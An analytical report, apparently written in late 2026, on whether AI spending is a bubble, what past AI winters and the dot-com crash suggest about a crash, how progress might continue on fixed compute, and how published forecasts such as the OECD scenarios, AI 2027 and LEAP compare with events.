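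Nvidia does this on a large scale. In September 2025, it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centres, but it bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). By late 2026, its stakes in private companies had reached $47.9 billion.

That is about a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate of $115.8 billion. Even if those companies had spent all of it on Nvidia's chips within one year, other money would have paid for about nine-tenths of Nvidia's sales. Direct investment of this kind therefore cannot account for the doubling of Nvidia's revenue.

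Guarantees are harder to judge. In August 2026, Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to back OpenAI's leases on an Ohio data-centre campus that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia will cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and what the owner can get by letting or selling the site, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). Nvidia will be the site's only chip supplier, and Huang expects as much as $200 billion of revenue from the first stage.

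Huang denied that this was circular financing. He was narrowly right, because the guarantee gives OpenAI no cash to spend on chips. But the risk is still circular, because Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI, one of its largest customers, failed. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse any payment, according to Nvidia's regulatory filing (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*), but that agreement might be worth very little if OpenAI were insolvent.

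The danger is not immediate, because each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first in 2028. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 17 November. A clause in the same filings lets an owner sell an Ohio building while keeping the right to Nvidia's payments. A bank that lent to the new owner, assuming the guarantee came with the building, would have no claim on Nvidia. Terms like these help explain why the Bank of England called AI financing "complex, circular and opaque".

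In the Federal Reserve's view, these arrangements meant that the largest companies could absorb losses that would otherwise hit weaker ones, but could also be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggested.

Weaker borrowers were already in trouble by November. CoreWeave said it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would borrow against its customers' contracts instead. Some other companies shelved bond sales, and the rating agency Moody's warned that weaker borrowers might struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

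Strong borrowers had no such trouble. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* mentions a $32 billion deal in late November that gave SpaceX access to chips. CoreWeave's banks were offering a loan backed by its contract with Meta, and they expected the loan to receive a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's other debt. Lenders were still funding AI, but they increasingly wanted a rich company behind each loan. Companies like CoreWeave therefore met the test for fragile borrowing, while Meta and Microsoft did not.

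### What a year's spending has to earn

Whether the cloud companies are building too much depends on how much their data centres will have to earn. Few chips stand idle today, but companies that cannot get enough computing in 2026 may still be ordering too much for 2028. The calculation below treats a data centre like a house with a mortgage. If it costs K, lasts n years and has to give investors a yearly return of r, it must earn this much each year after running costs:

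yearly earnings = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The example uses these assumptions:

- The four largest cloud companies spend $730 billion in 2026, all of it on AI data centres.
- Two-thirds goes on computing hardware that lasts five years, and one-third on buildings and power equipment that last 20. The split is Van Nieuwerburgh's, based on a campus that costs $8.2 billion.
- Investors require 10% a year. Hyperion's lenders get 6.58%, but shareholders expect more because they take the first losses.
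- After electricity, staff and other running costs, 60 cents of each dollar of revenue are left.

The hardware must then earn $128 billion a year and the buildings $29 billion, so

required revenue = (128 + 29) / 0.6 ≈ $262 billion a year

The result depends more on some assumptions than on others:

| Assumption changed | Required revenue a year |
|---|---|
| None | $262 billion |
| Hardware lasts seven years | $214 billion |
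| Investors require 6.58% | $233 billion |
| Hardware lasts three years | $374 billion |
| 40 cents of each dollar are left | $392 billion |

Raising the required return from 6.58% to 10% adds only an eighth to the revenue a project needs, because most of the money goes on hardware whose cost has to be recovered quickly. Shortening the hardware's life from five years to three adds more than two-fifths. Higher interest rates are a much smaller threat to a typical project than chips that go out of date early, though higher rates can still ruin a company that has to refinance its loans.

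The assumption that earnings stay level is also optimistic. The cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year, so old chips have to compete with better ones. If the hardware's earnings fell at that rate, the 2026 data centres would need about $410 billion of revenue in their first year and $135 billion in their fifth. A data centre that opened a year late, or was half empty at first, would lose revenue in the years when it could earn the most.

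A sudden fall in the cost of AI makes it harder for companies to earn back their investment unless use grows a lot, because they have already spent the money and still need as much revenue.

Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $118 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, less than half of the $262 billion, and they also had to pay their own staff out of that. In other respects the comparison is too harsh, because cloud companies also rent computing to many other customers and use AI in their own advertising and search, and some of the $730 billion pays for things unrelated to AI.

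Data centres built in other years need revenue too. On the same assumptions, the $416 billion spent in 2025 requires another $149 billion of revenue a year, and the $935 billion that JM Financial cites as the projection for 2027 would require $336 billion. By 2028, the three years of building would need about $750 billion a year, more than six times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. For AI revenue to grow by that multiple in two years, it would have to increase about 2.5-fold each year.

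Growth on that scale is possible. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in a single quarter, faster than the calculation requires. But OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October and November, so such growth can also stop quickly. The building plans are risky because they depend on two more years of exceptional growth, but they are not clearly a bubble, because a reasonable forecast could still justify them.

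The cloud companies also have time to cut their planned spending. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, predicted in September that if AI progress slowed, they would stop building and "just digest what they have". If they cancelled all their spending for 2027, the revenue they needed would fall from about $750 billion a year to $411 billion, and their cash flow would improve at once. Nvidia and the companies that build data centres on borrowed money would bear most of the loss. But the cloud companies could cancel only part of their 2027 spending, because they have already signed many of the leases and supply contracts.

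## Would a market crash bring an AI winter?

The bubble-and-winter path requires AI progress to stall, as well as data centres to be cancelled. People who expect this often point to two earlier winters, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. Both times, funders lost patience largely because AI had disappointed them. A crash in the next few years could come while models were still improving fast, in which case funding would fall before any slowdown in progress.

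### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

As applications for AI grants increased, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) opens with his survey and also contains replies from specialists. Lighthill found respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He saw little reason to pay for general-purpose robots, which researchers had defended as a bridge between the two fields.

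His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among 10 actions at each step has 10 billion possible 10-step plans and 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans, so a faster computer hardly helps. The programs that worked, such as one that inferred the structure of chemicals, relied on detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject.

British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, Congress had restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this restriction to 1969, while the historian Thomas Haigh dates it to 1973. The defence research agency DARPA, which paid for most American work on AI, then moved money out of robotics and demanded quicker practical results.

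Haigh denies that any of this amounted to a general decline. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he notes that SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than the society as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories whose members later shaped the field's memory of the period. Even Lighthill's report had a narrow target, because the council wanted grounds to stop funding one laboratory in Edinburgh.

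Membership measures interest in AI, not money or discoveries. But the National Research Council also supports Haigh on funding, since DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. The 1970s are therefore poor evidence that a field stops when it loses favour with funders. They are also weak evidence that today's AI would survive such a loss, because researchers then needed little more than a salary and time on a university computer.

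### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

In the early 1980s, companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected by interviewing specialists. The best known, XCON, initially used 480 rules to turn customers' orders for DEC computers into lists of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments also spent heavily, because they feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing programme, and Britain started funding AI again through its Alvey programme.

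Haigh argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the bust that followed was the real AI winter. Expert systems needed constant maintenance, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost only about $12 million a year, so DEC probably still saved more than it spent. Few other customers saved enough to pay for such a team.

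Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Their market collapsed in 1987, after general-purpose workstations from Sun and other companies could do the same work for less. This is probably the closest precedent for an efficiency shock that destroys an industry. It ruined the specialist suppliers but made computing cheaper for the researchers who had been their customers.

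Research funding held up longer than the companies did. American federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, the year after the Lisp market collapsed. By then, DARPA had abandoned its self-driving military vehicle and was losing interest in AI. Its information sciences budget, which covered basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

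Technical progress continued under other names. The research that led to today's models began in the 1980s as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because most people then took AI to mean rule-based programs. In 1988, the company Dragon Systems demonstrated a program that could recognise 8,000 words if the speaker paused between them. By 1997 it was selling one that recognised continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose throughout the years when they are said to have collapsed elsewhere.

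Dragon had an advantage that AI developers might lack after a crash today. Its founders decided to build the 1997 product because they saw that ordinary desktop computers would soon be fast enough to run it. Offices and households were paying for the faster chips in those computers, whatever happened to AI. The most advanced AI chips have few buyers outside the AI industry, so a crash would also remove much of the money for improving them.

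### What survived the dot-com crash

The dot-com crash is a closer parallel because the technology was already working when investors pulled out. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they had customers for, and several, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt. American spending on computing equipment began a long decline as a share of GDP. But the cable stayed in the ground for new owners to use, and the number of internet users rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

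AI chips have a much shorter useful life than cable, but most of them are new. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so about 60% of the installed total is less than a year old. If sales stopped and every chip lasted exactly five years, 85% of today's computing power would remain after three years, 61% after four and none after five. Owners would probably run old chips longer if they couldn't buy better ones. The industry would therefore have several years to find new investors before it lost most of its computing power.

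### What a crash would take from developers

In a crash, developers' budgets would shrink long before their chips wore out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that AI laboratories fund their research largely with investors' money rather than revenue. Without that investment, a developer would have to stop buying new chips, cancel its largest training runs and cut some of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model.

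Published methods and open-weight models would survive any bankruptcy, and the best open models are only months behind the leading models. The largest cloud companies could also keep building from their own earnings, though Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would have to cut their capital expenditure because each now spends more than its business brings in.

A developer that survived a crash might even get more computing power than before. Epoch AI points out that users outside the leading laboratories account for much of the world's AI compute. If some of those users went out of business, the laboratories could rent their chips, probably at a lower price.

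Developers can also change how they use the chips they have. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Moving half of the remaining 90% into final runs would make them 5.5 times as large, which is about a year of normal growth. But the company could do this only once, and it would make fewer discoveries afterwards.

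Training for longer would help less. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and leading developers are likely to reach that limit around 2027.

### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Suppose that training compute grows c-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows e-fold, and capability depends on the two multiplied together. If compute stops growing and efficiency doesn't slow, the share of the growth rate that remains is

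log(e) / (log(c) + log(e))

With c at 4 and e at 3, this share is 44%. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year, which lowers the share to 41%.

Time horizons have recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. At 41% of that rate, they would double every 8.9 months. That would count as stalled under this report's definitions, because the doubling time would be more than twice its 2026 value. But it would be only a little longer than the seven months that researchers measured for 2019 to 2025, a period nobody called a winter. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as Anson Ho has guessed, 59% of the growth rate would remain, and horizons would double about every six months.

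These figures are too optimistic if efficiency gains themselves need more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this kind of dependence would mean. They assumed that algorithms improve through experiments, and that the compute available for experiments sets the pace:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

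Here A is the current level of efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Growth in training compute and efficiency then slows together, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

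Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. Plotted on logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute along roughly the same line in both families, though they levelled off slightly for the largest models. The result supports the link between training compute and capability, but not the assumption about experiments.

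They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. When they required 80% success, the delay was seven years. A slowdown delays distant goals most, because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace.

The rule now looks weaker. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, while training compute has kept growing at about the same rate, roughly 4- to 5-fold a year. Something else must have sped up progress, perhaps reasoning methods or AI's help with research. Whitfill and colleagues had deliberately excluded the possibility that AI labour could overcome a shortage of compute.

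Cunningham and colleagues include AI's help. They calculate that progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the present figure is 9%, and they think it has been rising. In the simplest version of their model, a company whose staff and chips are frozen would improve its algorithms at this rate:

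yearly gain in efficiency = 1.1 × A^0.585

A starts at 1 when the freeze begins, and 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, the current yearly growth factor. The exponent is 0.09 × 6.5, where 6.5 is the number of index points gained each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. If AI gave no help, the exponent would be 0.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency on the old trend | With AI's present help | With no help from AI |
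|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 8.0 | 4.3 |

With AI's present help, progress would continue but become much slower, with the time horizon taking about 11 months to double in the first year and 19 months in the third. If AI's contribution rose from 9% to 15%, efficiency would stay close to its old trend even with a fixed stock of chips. A crash in 2028 could therefore slow AI progress much less than the same crash in 2026.

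### A crash that only halves investment

A complete freeze is also an extreme assumption. If yearly spending on chips instead fell to half its 2026 level and stayed there, performance per dollar would still improve about 1.4-fold a year, and few installed chips would need replacing soon. Installed computing power would therefore keep growing, by about 1.4-fold a year for the first two years.

If training compute grew at that rate and efficiency kept tripling, capability would grow at 53% of its present rate. Time horizons would double every 6.8 months, just fast enough not to count as stalled. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, capability would grow at only about a fifth of its present rate in the long run, and time horizons would double every 17 months. The same collapse in investment could therefore cause a modest or a severe slowdown, depending on whether better algorithms require ever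 more compute.

I think the modest slowdown is more likely in the first year or two, because developers could use ideas they already have and take over other companies' chips. The severe slowdown becomes more plausible the longer investment stays low.

### The recession that might follow

In an essay published as AI shares were falling, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than followed the technology boom of the 1990s. He thinks even a short recession would leave unemployment high for several years. According to Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), the dot-com recession was mild partly because debt played a small role in that boom. AI companies have borrowed far more, which supports Krugman's prediction of a worse recession.

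Other forecasters expect less harm. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard thinks an AI bust could destroy $20 trillion of wealth but cause only a mild American downturn, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). His main reason is that the United States imports most data-centre equipment, so South Korea and Taiwan would lose many of the orders. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics expects an investment bust to cut American growth by 0.3 percentage points, which would not cause a recession by itself.

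The disagreement is mostly about household spending. If the four largest cloud companies halved their spending, they would cut about $365 billion a year. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports the economist Jason Furman's estimate that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports. At that share, American suppliers would lose only about $90 billion. If Americans bore the whole $20 trillion loss of wealth and cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a conventional assumption, they would spend $600 billion less a year, around 2% of GDP.

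That would be enough for a recession if it happened quickly. But Oxford Economics finds that households typically take five quarters to adjust fully to a change in wealth, which gives the government time to respond. Krugman doubts it would respond, because he expects the White House and Congress to disagree about what to do. Furman is less sure, and points out that falls in share prices alone have rarely caused recessions.

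In a recession, businesses might cancel their AI subscriptions to save money, but Planet Money describes research suggesting that recessions are often when companies replace workers with machines. Furman fears that companies that replaced workers with AI in a recession would never hire them back. If many companies did this, AI developers' revenue could recover well before employment did, and it would pay for some of the training that investors had stopped funding.

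### Would China gain from an American crash?

Chatham House argues that China could benefit from a crash. American developers would raise their prices and turn to government and defence contracts, leaving ordinary customers in many countries looking for something cheaper. Chinese companies could supply it, often together with telecoms networks and other infrastructure. Once a country had built its services around Chinese AI, switching would be expensive. China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital would protect its developers from a loss of confidence on Wall Street.

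One premise of this argument is out of date. Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, which might have explained why American investors would leave and why cheap models would be good enough, but models have improved greatly since then. If progress continued, customers with difficult work would still have a reason to pay for the best models, and a crash would be less likely to push American companies out of the ordinary market.

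China's developers also have weaknesses. A slowdown in the United States would leave them with fewer new models to copy, and an American crash wouldn't lift the export rules on chips. Chatham House expects Washington might tighten them. Some Chinese developers need private investors, who could become more cautious at the same time as American ones.

China is more likely to gain market share, because good cheap models already exist and selling them requires no further breakthrough. If China did start to pull ahead, the American government might pay for AI research, as it did in 1983 when it feared Japan.

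## What do published scenarios and forecasts say?

Most published accounts of AI's future focus on technical progress, and few discuss at length what happens if funding runs out. The accounts are still worth comparing with the three paths, because several contain date-specific predictions that can already be checked against the events of 2026.

### Scenarios written for governments

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and extended past trends, using evidence up to October 2025. They rated AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, where 5 roughly matches human ability. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each.

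| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It doubles once more and stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The recent trend holds | About a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

Some of the scenarios have historical parallels. The speed of passenger aircraft stopped rising around 1960 because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. DNA sequencing, by contrast, got cheaper at an increasing rate because new methods kept replacing old ones.

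Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and they gave no probabilities. Most of the specialists expected something between slowing and continuing progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

A year later, the numbers for the two slower scenarios are out of date. METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, far beyond the four-hour limit on software skills in the stalling scenario. If this task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 48 hours early in 2027, more than three years earlier than in the slowing scenario. The comparison is rough because METR now uses harder tasks than those behind the OECD's figures, and task length does not measure robotics or social skills.

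Even the accelerating scenario looks slow by this measure. If the doubling time starts at seven months, the long-run average that the OECD cites, and each doubling is 10% faster than the last, then after n doublings

doubling time = 7 × 0.9ⁿ months

time elapsed = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The doubling time falls to 3.6 months after about 34 months, in August 2028. METR measured that rate in November 2026, 21 months earlier. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since METR's earlier estimate for the years since 2023 was already 4.3 months.

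AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

They treat a large fall in investment as one of several possible causes of a stall, and point out that a purely technical stall could coincide with high investment. As evidence against a slowdown, they cite a projection that the five biggest-spending American technology companies would put $736 billion into capital expenditure over 2025 and 2026. The large cloud companies are now on course for nearly $1.2 trillion.

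*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations using morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each several possible values, and looks for combinations that make sense together. Two uncertainties with three values each, such as the pace of capability growth and the state of finance, give nine combinations. Six such uncertainties would give 729, so the analyst has to choose a few to write up.

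The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. They were chosen partly for plausibility, but also to provoke thought and help officials test their policies. A policy that works in all five is probably robust, but the selection doesn't imply that each scenario has a one-in-five chance.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. They differ in other ways too, including how widely people use AI, whether it replaces workers and how far countries cooperate.

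### AI 2027 and its scores

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, an extreme version of the breakthrough path, in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain builds AI that takes over coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group based the scenario on trend extrapolations, war games and expert advice, and included many specific figures, such as revenues and company valuations.

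In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, and a preliminary update in July raised it to 0.75.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
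| Leading developer's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives a score between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. One measure, the time horizon at 80% success, has two scores. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group had published by mistake.

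Revenue has stayed ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

In February, the speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped researchers in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. The help had been growing at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower base.

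In the story, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 0.65 times the story's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 0.75 times, from roughly August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to take longer than this calculation implies, because growth in computing and staff would probably slow.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had reversed their view of the research speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance.

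They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. Several methods gave dates:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | Late 2027 |
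| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods counts for less because several of them rely on the same evidence from one company, much of it redacted. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.4-fold, which is Toby Ord's lower figure, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, as METR guessed, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3-fold. The five-month lead could then disappear.

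Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also complains that forecasters should have done much of this shortening months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays before a new AI method becomes a reliable product and before organisations learn to use that product well. They expect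 the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

This argument is about AI's effects rather than its test scores, so it could hold even after a good deal of technical progress. The November proofs hardly count against it, since proving a theorem does not require institutions such as hospitals to change their procedures. Revenue is a better test. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $118 billion a year is a lot for such young companies and strong evidence that some customers adopt AI quickly, but it is only about 0.4% of American GDP.

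Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is closest to the steady disruption path, though they do not forecast whether followers will take the leaders' profits. If adoption takes decades, as they argue, and AI chips last about five years, the owners of today's data centres could lose their money even though the technology works. In the two-variable table of outcomes, that would be a collapse in finance with capability growth unchanged.

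The two groups later wrote a joint article on their points of agreement. One is that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much more general and autonomous system. Much of their disagreement is about whether such a system is close, so a year of ordinary adoption would be weak evidence for either side.

### What panels and markets predict

The largest regular source of probability forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 survey.

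Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplied by the 80%, these give overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

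Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their definition requires AI to beat the best human experts at virtually everything. That is more ability than the panel's definition requires, yet they expect it decades sooner. The panel's extra conditions about price and agreement may explain some of the gap. The panel also answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic. But most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

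Experts and superforecasters also estimated how important AI will be by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it will rank as the technology of the century, like electricity, and another 35% that it will rank higher still, with agriculture or even the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 34% and 31.5%. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's importance, superforecasters more than experts.

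Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a panel survey that also included technology companies' valuations and the construction of very large data centres.

Market odds are much weaker evidence, and traders in a play-money market lose no real money when they are wrong. In March 2026, one such market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, gave a 70% chance that OpenBrain's real counterpart would have annual revenue of $45 billion in 2026, a 48% chance that AI could do everything taught in a computer science degree, and a 9% chance that China would nationalise its AI research.

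### Forecasts that 2026 has overtaken

| Forecast or question | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on Forecasting Research Institute's panel: longest time horizon at 80% success will be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| Same panel: even chance of an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030 | April–May 2026 | At METR's latest doubling time, due around October 2026 |
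| Manifold: 70% chance of $45 billion in annual revenue | March 2026 | Anthropic needs only $11.8 billion in the fourth quarter, 70% of its third-quarter revenue |

The second row is a projection. It assumes that the horizon at 80% success has doubled as fast as the one at 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Alpöge and Claude settled that question 14 months later by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

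Individual forecasters had similar trouble. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the time-horizon prediction already looked clearly too low.

A list like this makes forecasters seem more cautious than they are, because a forecast for December can prove too low by March but can't prove too high until December has passed. Forecasts for 2025, which can all now be checked, were more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents, Lifland and Kokotajlo report, expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The best model scored 81%. The same respondents underestimated leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

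### Why the forecasts are hard to compare

| Source | Closest paths | End date | Treatment of finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | All three, by pace of capability | 2030 | One possible cause of a stall |
| *AI 2027* | Breakthrough | End of 2027 | Predicts revenues and valuations |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Steady disruption | Decades | No forecast of investment |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None directly | 2026 to 2100 | Separate questions on valuations and building |

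Different end dates alone make these scenarios and forecasts hard to compare. A breakthrough in 2029 would make *AI 2027* wrong, fit the OECD's accelerating scenario, and barely surprise a panel member who expects AGI by 2039.

Scenarios also define "stalled" differently. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. The threshold for the bubble-and-winter path is a doubling time above 7.2 months, and the trend that the OECD started from would only just avoid counting as stalled by that measure.

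The panel's progress scenarios have a similar problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that even the slow-progress option for 2030 seemed to include a kind of household robot that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect until mid-2032. The survey offered no option for someone who expected progress to stall.

The error in that title is that the institute first reported the panel's answers as if they were probabilities, when people had been asked to predict how the panel would eventually judge progress. Someone who answers 30% for rapid progress may see a 30% chance that every panel member will choose it, or may be certain that three in ten will. In the second case, rapid progress has almost no chance of being the majority's verdict. The institute corrected its report, as readers noted under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.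 Tadepalli's 49% for an intelligence explosion is also not a probability.

Separate forecasts of capability and finance cannot be turned into odds for the three paths either, because each path combines an outcome for capability with one for finance. If a collapse in investment has a 20% chance and a stall in capability has a 10% chance, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 10%. It would be 2% if the two were unrelated, and 10% if a stall never happened without a collapse. A panel estimating the chance of a bubble and winter would have to ask how likely a stall is if investment collapses.

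## Which observations would tell the paths apart?

Forecasts disagree too much to settle which path AI is on, but anyone can revise an estimate as events come in. An event favours one path over another only if the two paths gave it different probabilities beforehand:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event on path A / probability of the event on path B)

Suppose a piece of news was 60% likely on the breakthrough path and 20% likely on the steady disruption path. It triples the odds of a breakthrough relative to steady disruption. Even dramatic news leaves those odds unchanged if it was equally likely on both paths.

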